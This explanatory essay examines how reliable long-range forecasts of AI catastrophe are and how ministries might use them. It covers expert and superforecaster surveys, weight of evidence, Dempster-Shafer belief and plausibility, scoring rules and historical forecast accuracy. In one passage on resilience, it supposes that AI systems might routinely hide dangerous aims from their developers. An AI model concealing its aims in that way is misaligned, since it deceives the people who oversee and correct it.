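# How far long-range forecasts of AI risk can guide decisions and spending

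## The forecasts and the decisions that use them

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many extend decades ahead, and people usually state them as probabilities. Researchers collect these estimates from AI specialists, people with good forecasting records and the public, and offer them to governments, funders and AI companies to help them decide what to fund, restrict or prepare for. People who study the forecasts disagree about how much they can guide such decisions.

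Suppose a ministry has to set a budget for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. It could consult forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which specialists and generalists spent months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The median, or middle, answer of 29 AI experts was a 3% chance of that extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly over months to a few years. Rose Hadshar reported both figures, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies of expert forecasts.

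The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. For a lesser disaster, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same groups gave 12% and 2.13%. The ministry's figure therefore varies four- to sixfold with the definition and about eightfold with the choice of adviser. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that the AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter putting the extinction risk at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less.

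Neither figure measures what the money would achieve, so even if the first group is right, that would not be enough to justify the ministry spending eight times as much.

### Three kinds of forecast

People often run together three quantities: the chance that a dangerous capability arrives by some date, the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive, and the fraction of the risk that a given measure would remove (its relative risk reduction). If catastrophe requires the capability, and the measure works equally well whenever the capability arrives, then:

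risk removed = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival) × relative risk reduction

The first two terms multiply to give the headline figure. If the chance of extinction is 3%, as the experts estimate, a programme that removes a hundredth of the risk lowers that chance by 3 in 10,000. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the same programme lowers it by about 0.4 in 10,000. But if the superforecasters thought the programme would remove 8% of the risk, they would also get 3 in 10,000, and by this measure the programme would be worth as much to them as to the experts. The ministry has heard only about the eightfold disagreement over the size of the risk, and not about any disagreement over how much of it the programme would remove.

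Some forecasts estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panel will agree that AGI exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If the panel agrees, the median expert expects this agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance each of 2039 or earlier and 2065 or later. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

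These dates help in deciding which policies to adopt first, though they don't forecast harm. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort policies by how far they depend on such dates. The case for aggressive safety requirements in the near term depends on AGI being close, while a wait-and-see approach to the workforce makes sense only if it is not. Technical expertise inside government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are worth having in either case, so a ministry that funds only these has little need to know whether the date is 2039 or 2065.

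A headline figure for the risk of AI catastrophe combines the chance that advanced AI arrives with a separate judgement of how likely catastrophe is if it does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then. A ministry that gives rapid progress one chance in five, and for simplicity treats all the rest as slow, gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If it raises rapid progress to one chance in two, it gets 6%, even though the estimated risk in each scenario is unchanged.

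Hadshar describes an attempt to separate the two judgements in the 2022 tournament. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who had put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225% gave 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Among the experts who answered, the figure rose from 2% to 6%. These results are not a safe guide to why the groups disagree, because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. Anyone who read it literally may have repeated an earlier answer, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts across all fields. If the respondents did have AI extinction in mind, the assumption shrank the gap between the groups only from ninefold to sixfold, which would mean that they disagree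 mainly about what happens after AGI arrives.

Anyone deciding whether to allow or slow a technology needs the conditional figure, meaning the risk if the technology is developed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster growth that transformative AI might bring. That growth comes only if transformative AI is developed, so the planner has to weigh it against the risk in those futures. An updated version of the paper also cites Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose users in March 2026 put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The AI estimate is an average that includes futures in which transformative AI is never developed, so it understates the risk the planner should weigh.

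Anyone setting a budget also needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. A few studies do estimate such effects. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. A ministry can use that relative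 reduction of about two thirds to judge what its spending might achieve. However, the forecast covers only one year in the near future.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a broader survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which asked 272 experts about 24 risks over a five-year horizon. For AI misalignment, roughly the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome fell by 8 percentage points, to 9%, when they assumed "pragmatic mitigations". The survey described these only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies. Without a specified set of policies, nobody can estimate what the mitigations would cost.

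Sometimes the size of the risk hardly affects the choice. Hadshar reports that both groups in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing extinction risks, and of 100 extra researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when they divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. If so, a ministry with a small sum to spend could get the same advice from both groups.

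Other choices do depend on who is right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same tournament's forecasts to calculate whether faster science is worth its dangers. The experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of death 18 times that implied by the superforecasters', but both risks are too low to change the return on science much. For extinction, the experts' figure is 143 times the superforecasters', and whether faster science is worth the risk plausibly depends on which group one believes.

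### Grading a forecast

All these figures are subjective probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly a person expects an event, whether or not they are based on a known frequency. An insurer bases its figure for car accidents on a long record of accidents. An expert who gives a 3% chance of extinction from AI has no such record and is reporting a degree of belief. Readers can't tell from the number how much evidence supports that belief.

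The form of a question can greatly change the forecast. In a comment on the institute's announcement, a reader cited a public survey in which people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it was weaker among tournament participants because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. That is plausible, but the size of the difference was unknown.

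We can learn almost nothing about a forecaster from one forecast of 3%. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, has excellent calibration but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

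Scoring rules give better scores to forecasts that are informative as well as calibrated. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In the institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. That forecast scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if one of them does and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 if none does, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The rule also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A person who believes the probability is p expects a score of p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

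Even a question this concrete needs careful wording. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The 25% forecast scores 1.39 if a government acts and 0.29 if none does. The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but good forecasts on other questions can lower the average, whereas the logarithmic score is infinite. Brier scores differ very little between small probabilities for events that don't happen. If AI causes no extinction by 2100, the ministry's first group of advisers will score 0.0009 and its second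 about 0.00001.

The name "superforecaster" comes from Philip Tetlock's two decades of research on forecasting. Superforecasters earned their standing by being accurate on questions that resolve soon, mostly in geopolitics and economics. Hadshar sees limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects, long horizons or events without precedent. Early results on AI are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters were especially prone to underestimate AI progress. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that they predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial better than biosecurity and virology experts did.

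### Forecasts as a reason to act

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise mainly US policymakers on using forecasts. Language models drafted most of the text under their direction. The report cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task is 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. It advises agencies to prepare contingency plans for near-term AGI, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. However, Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as low in robustness because they lack a track record. They give high ratings to the direction in which the dates have moved, trends in computing power and capital investment.

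So the forecasts play a fairly modest role here, adding a scenario to the list of things to plan for. The case for spending is instead that a government caught unprepared by a dangerous capability loses far more than one that built its testing capacity too early. Sarma and colleagues also raise the obvious objection that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precaution.

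Saeri and colleagues rely more heavily on the numbers. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if current practices continue. Under many frameworks for governing risk, they write, a 10% chance over five years would be "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory mitigation, and they conclude that significantly more action is needed. In a footnote, however, they call 10% a descriptive reference level and describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. If 10% is only a convenient mark for comparing 24 sets of answers, it can't also be the threshold for mandatory mitigation. "Catastrophic" here also includes financial losses of more than $100 billion, so a minister who set these figures beside the 3% for extinction would be comparing very different events.

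*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base policy on these estimates. The essay grants that a credible 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority. But it objects that the estimates are guesses, based on neither past cases nor a tested theory, and that a government owes people a better explanation for the burdens it imposes on them. It allows that forecasts may still help companies and other private decision makers. It also concedes that no forecast has a single correct reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a frequency, and so calls AI's lack of one "a matter of degree, not kind". In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the tournament, acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented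 events, but think such methods can inform high-stakes debates.

The ministry still has three questions to answer. How well founded is a figure such as 3% or 0.38%? Do its grounds differ from those of other long-range forecasts in degree or in kind? Given those grounds, which decisions can the figure support?

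## Probability, weight of evidence and ignorance

Two analysts can give a ministry the same probability based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose both say that the next major AI system to reach the market has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. One has studied ten comparable releases, of which one led to an accident. The other has studied a thousand, of which a hundred did.

A Beta distribution, which spreads a person's belief over the possible values of an unknown rate, can represent what each analyst knows. In Beta(a, b), a and b work like counts of releases with and without an accident, and the probability of an accident at the next release is a/(a + b). The first analyst has Beta(1, 9) and the second has Beta(100, 900), so both start at 10%. If the next release causes an accident, each adds one to a. The first analyst's probability rises to 2/11, or 18.2%, and the second's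 to 101/1,001, or 10.1%. If ten releases pass without an accident instead, the first analyst's probability falls to 5% and the second's to 9.9%.

The difference doesn't matter for a decision about the next release alone, because the expected loss is the same, but it does matter over ten releases. The second analyst's distribution implies a 65% chance of at least one accident, while the first's implies only 53%, because the first analyst has just ten cases, too few to rule out an accident rate close to zero. A ministry that knew only the 10% estimate and compounded it over ten releases would get 65% for both analysts.

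John Maynard Keynes named this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He wrote that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always increases its "weight", because the judgement then rests on more evidence. He doubted that people could measure weight in general, or even compare it outside a restricted class of cases. Measuring it is still difficult. The spread of the distribution is an unreliable measure because it can widen as evidence accumulates. After an accident, the first analyst's standard deviation rises from about 9 to 11 percentage points, even though the analyst has learned something. The total a + b rises with every case, but it is available only when the evidence consists of countable cases.

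Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure the weight of evidence by how imprecise a probability is. Peden uses it to answer a puzzle from Karl Popper. Before anyone tosses a coin, we might give heads a probability of one half. After a million tosses, half of them heads, we still say one half, so the number doesn't reflect what we learned. If we start with a wide range of probabilities, the range narrows towards one half as the tosses add evidence, so its width reflects how much we have learned.

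The philosopher Brian Skyrms later called a probability resilient if it would change little when a person learned other relevant facts. James Joyce, another philosopher, argued that weightier evidence tends to make people's beliefs about the underlying chances more stable. Resilience is useful for forecasts of extinction, where there are no earlier cases to count. A forecaster who gives extinction a 3% probability can still say how much that figure would change if, for example, researchers showed that AI systems routinely hide dangerous aims from their developers.

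### Confidence in an estimate

Intelligence agencies already ask analysts for their confidence as well as a probability. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue that "confidence" covers three things that matter to decisions in different ways: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information.

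Reliability is the extent to which a judgement depends on evidence about the case rather than on prior beliefs. A doctor might tell a patient that she probably doesn't have a rare disease because few people have it. The same reassurance after several tests is more reliable, even if the probability is the same. In standard decision theory, reliability doesn't affect the choice, since only the probability enters the expected value. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that many people think a government needs concrete evidence before it harms someone. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so Hayden said he could give this judgement only with low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike.

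The range of reasonable opinion is how far informed people could differ about the right probability. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When President Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell explained that his colleagues trusted their methods after recent successes, while he remembered the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons. Averaging the two figures would have hidden both the disagreement and the reason for it.

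Responsiveness is how much the estimate is likely to change with further study, given the time and money available. Unlike resilience, it depends on whether new evidence will arrive. The first analyst's 10% isn't resilient, so it may be worth waiting if another release is due next month, but not if the next one is years away. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate of its probability would be speculative, but more study would probably not change it in time to help. The same may be true of a forecast of extinction by 2100, in which case low confidence is no reason for the ministry to postpone its budget.

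Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to these distinctions by giving 223 national security professionals three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. They randomly varied the probability and each element of confidence. Support for acting rose when the probability was higher, when analysts disagreed less and when there was less prospect of learning more. The effect of more reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance. Even when analysts said that more study was unlikely to change their view, respondents were more willing to delay if the analysts disagreed (5.01 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale).

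In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three elements. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed systematically from question to question. So people with no special training can tell the three elements apart, although the experiment could not show whether their ratings were right.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

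In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Nobody knows which side a roll will turn up, and risk analysts call this uncertainty about chance aleatoric. Readers also don't know what is on the hidden sides, which is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. Looking at those sides would remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

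The economist Frank Knight drew a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, from the structure of a game or a long record, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. People can therefore lack knowledge and still face risk in Knight's sense. If we knew that the factory puts stars on half of all sides, we could calculate the chance of a star without seeing the other three sides. Without such a fact, we face Knightian uncertainty about them. Keynes made a related point in his *General Theory*. As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes, he explained there that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

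One response is to use an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities, when the evidence does not support a single number. The hidden sides could have zero to three stars, so the chance of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6. On a common interpretation, a person with that range would pay up to 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a star comes up, would sell one for no less than 67 cents, and would do neither at prices in between. A Beta distribution also covers many possible rates, but its average fixes a single fair price. Without such an average, anyone who uses a range also needs a rule for choosing when a policy looks worthwhile at one end of the range and wasteful at the other.

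### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn argues that lack of knowledge dominates forecasts of AI catastrophe and that a single probability hides it. He proposes adding two measures from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The first, belief, is the strength of the evidence for a claim. The second, plausibility, is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Three of the die's six sides are visible, and one of those has a star. Belief in a star is 1/6, the share of sides known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known not to have one. Lohn takes 1/3 as a reasonable probability, since one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides we haven't seen.

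Ordinary probability can't represent ignorance separately, because any probability not assigned to a claim must go to its negation. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a man of murder. Her testimony gives 80% Belief in his guilt, but it doesn't give 20% Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, we have learned nothing about whether he did it.

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is C and Plausibility is C + I. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves ignorance out:

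p = C/(C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability. An expert who says 0.25 might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0]. This expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence mostly points away from catastrophe. Another might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The probability is still 0.001/0.004 = 0.25, but this expert has almost no evidence either way, and their Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997. A minister could reasonably want more research in the second case and see little use for it in the first.

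The same arithmetic might explain some disagreements. Lohn cites a study in which people concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and sceptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only on the strength of the case against it. Nobody asked them the extra questions, and Lohn doesn't claim that they hold these views. He infers from what they said that their Beliefs probably differ too.

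He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Some experiments suggest that such wording matters. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, statements about confidence prompted people to think about what they knew, while statements about likelihood prompted them to think about chance.

### Converting and combining the triplets

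The claim that both triplets mean 0.25 depends on Lohn's formula, which is one of several ways to convert a triplet into a probability. *The intersection probability* (2022) describes some of these, including Milan Daniel's "relative belief" method, which gives Lohn's formula in this two-outcome case. A common alternative, from Philippe Smets, splits ignorance evenly between the outcomes. As *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) explains, the reasoning is that someone with no grounds for favouring one outcome should treat them as equally likely. A third method divides the Plausibility of catastrophe by the sum of the Plausibilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe.

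| Triplet [C, N, I] | Ignorance left out | Ignorance split evenly | Plausibilities compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

With an even split, the die gives 5/12 rather than 1/3, and the expert with almost no evidence gives about 0.50 rather than 0.25. The sceptics and the concerned group in Lohn's example would have probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.50, so their disagreement would shrink from 250-fold to twofold.

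The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the formula, which makes an expert certain of catastrophe when they have slight evidence for it, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. With no evidence, the formula divides zero by zero. Lohn's footnote adds that ignorance is "effectively a uniform prior", which could mean that the expert starts from even odds and lets the evidence shift them in the ratio of C to N. That reading yields his formula, but it also lets a tiny amount of evidence move the expert as far as a large amount in the same ratio.

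The even split assigns a 50% chance to a catastrophe when a person knows nothing about it, and few ministries would accept that figure for every threat that nobody has studied. It also loses information, like any conversion to a single number. *Isopignistic Canonical Decomposition via Belief Evolution Network* (2024) notes that infinitely many different states of evidence lead to the same probability under this method.

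The result of combining experts' views also depends on how their doubt is interpreted and which rule is used. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's own, because two independent sources support catastrophe and neither supports the opposite. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other, and the weight on contradictory pairs is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and scales up what is left, giving a Belief of 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. No ignorance remains, so the Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving 0.03 to catastrophe, 0.68 to no catastrophe and 0.29 to ignorance, for a Plausibility of 0.32. The same two experts can therefore yield a Plausibility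 of 4% or 32%, depending on the rule.

Dempster's and Yager's rules give closer results when there is less conflict. If an analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable, the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], and Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.078 and Yager's 0.076. However, it now matters whether we combine the triplets before or after converting them to probabilities. If we convert first, Lohn's formula recovers 15% and 20%, and combining these by Bayes' theorem from even odds gives about 4%. If we combine first by Dempster's rule and then convert, we get about 16%. Converting by comparing Plausibilities instead gives about 39% in either order. *Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (2020) calls this the only conversion consistent with Dempster's rule, though consistency isn't much of a reason to believe the 39%.

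Both rules also assume that the experts provide independent evidence. AI experts have often read the same papers, so the rules can count shared evidence twice and exaggerate what the experts know. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which finds a compromise between the experts' views. It gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] here.

Lohn concedes much of this. He counts the variety of rules, with their "strange and varied outcomes", as an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they could be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities. He mainly wants to communicate risk better, and he allows that probability may be the best tool. That makes the two extra questions easier to defend than the formulas, because a minister can learn from the answers without combining them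 into one number.

Plausibility needs careful use even in communicating risk. Lohn expects ignorance about AI could produce alarmingly high Plausibility figures, which might motivate stronger policy. But Plausibility is high whenever there is little evidence against a claim, including when nobody has looked for any. A ministry that acted on Plausibility alone would have to take every unexamined threat seriously.

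A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities and updates them on evidence, could reply that none of these new methods are necessary. For the die, we can give equal probability to zero, one, two or three hidden stars. The chance of a star is then equally likely to be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The lowest and highest of these values match Belief and Plausibility, and this approach also gives us a way to update the probabilities after each roll. The two analysts' Beta distributions likewise show how much evidence each has, so the problem is reporting only the average.

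Lohn objects that a distribution imposes structure that people can rarely justify. He has a point, because anyone who describes their ignorance with a distribution has to decide how ignorant they are. An analyst with Beta(0.1, 0.9) also gives 10%, but one accident would take that analyst to 55%, not 18.2%. Someone with very little evidence may be unable to choose between those two distributions. But an expert has to make a similar judgement to report ignorance of 0.996 rather than 0.9. The triplet lets experts set aside weight for what they don't know, but they still have to decide how much.

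### Whether precise numbers help

Even with evidence this thin, expressing a probability in words can mislead more than giving a number. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed in vague language. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, collected between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They divided the probability scale into bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and compared the Brier scores of the rounded and original forecasts. Seven equal bands correspond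 to a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain", three to low, medium and high confidence, and two to statements such as "we judge that".

On average, forecasters' scores became 1.9% worse when their forecasts were rounded to seven bands, 11.8% worse with three and 31.4% worse with two. Superforecasters lost more, with a median loss of 10.2% with seven bands and 54.7% with three, partly because their original errors were so small that even slight rounding made a large proportional difference. Every group lost accuracy on average, even untrained people working alone. This is good evidence that numerical probabilities for complex political events carry information.

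The evidence for precision is weaker at the low probabilities common in forecasts of AI catastrophe. For forecasts below about 14%, rounding to seven bands slightly improved the median Brier score across all forecasters and improved the logarithmic score by 7.5%. Superforecasters still lost accuracy when their forecasts in this range were rounded. But the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about 11 levels across the whole scale, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The ministry's 0.38% and 3% would both fall in the lowest level.

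Friedman and colleagues note other limits. The participants were volunteers who all gave numbers, so the study simulated vague language by rounding and didn't randomly assign some people to use words. The forecasts were also short-range, made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none looked several years ahead. Precision was useful at every horizon tested, but the study didn't test whether a forecaster's choice of 3% over 1% carries any information about 2100.

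## How accurate long-range forecasts have been in other fields

The forecasts in that tournament looked 76 days ahead on average, so they are little help in judging a forecast for 2100. For that we need forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and whose target dates have passed, but few exist in a form that can be scored.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of how accurate long-range forecasts had been. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, and he commissioned another, but he thought he could learn little from any of them.

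Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and the researchers who tried to score it found two sources, neither with a figure for that year. Most forecasters also left out how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Forecasters may not have tried very hard to be accurate either, since Muehlhauser knows of no prominent exercise whose organisers or funders later checked the results.

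A precise forecast that is nearly right may still show no skill. Another forecast from 1980 had the world's population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 4% too high. But most of those 6.1 billion people were already alive in 1975 or easy to anticipate from the trend, and the forecast of growth alone was about an eighth too high. To judge the forecaster's skill, we would have to compare the forecast with a baseline, such as a simple extension of the trend. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons are rarely possible.

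Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* cites Tetlock's 2005 book for the claim that experts on politics and economics sometimes do little better than chance. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy in that research fell towards chance over five years, but by less than he had assumed. The book had almost no results for longer horizons, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due.

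### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored those 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 Tetlock had asked 13 people about 21 countries and groups that might acquire nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, again about 21 candidates, and also asked them about 40 possible secessions and border changes. He counted people as experts if the subject was a large part of their professional work. Four of the first group and 11 of the second were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the second were experts on borders.

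Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple rules. The first rule always gives a probability of zero, so its score equals the share of questions that resolved as yes. For the nuclear questions, that was 5 of 42 over 25 years, or 0.12. The second rule gives every question the true frequency of the event, which is an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

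| Questions and horizon | Always zero | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

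Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the non-experts' 0.092, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Errors grew about 2.5 times faster with each extra year on borders than on nuclear weapons. Even so, both groups beat both rules at 25 years on borders and nuclear weapons alike.

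The nuclear experts did better mainly because they distinguished more sharply between countries that went on to test and declare weapons and those that did not. Their average 25-year forecast was 72% for the first group and 9% for the second, against 52% and 13% for non-experts. Experts and non-experts were both well calibrated, with stated probabilities that typically differed from the actual frequencies by about four or five percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 72%, but it is larger than the difference between the ministry's two figures for AI extinction, 3% and 0.38%.

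Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear experts and non-experts both overestimated proliferation over 25 years, but the experts did so less. When the experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate somewhat, since their careers depend on the dangers they study, but didn't find this. So a ministry can't dismiss AI experts' higher figures just because they are specialists, although AI experts may still exaggerate where nuclear experts didn't.

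The study also tested whether people understood how risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. People who forecast a five-year risk of 10% or more mostly raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because their errors were largely random and cancelled out.

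These results come from small samples and hurried answers. The forecasters judged about one country a minute, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought a risk was nearer zero than 10% had to say zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but Tetlock and colleagues had to replace the zeros with a small probability to keep the logarithmic score finite. They chose 1%, which gives a score of 4.6 if the event happens, while 0.1% would have given 6.9. A study with this scale therefore can't show whether people can tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

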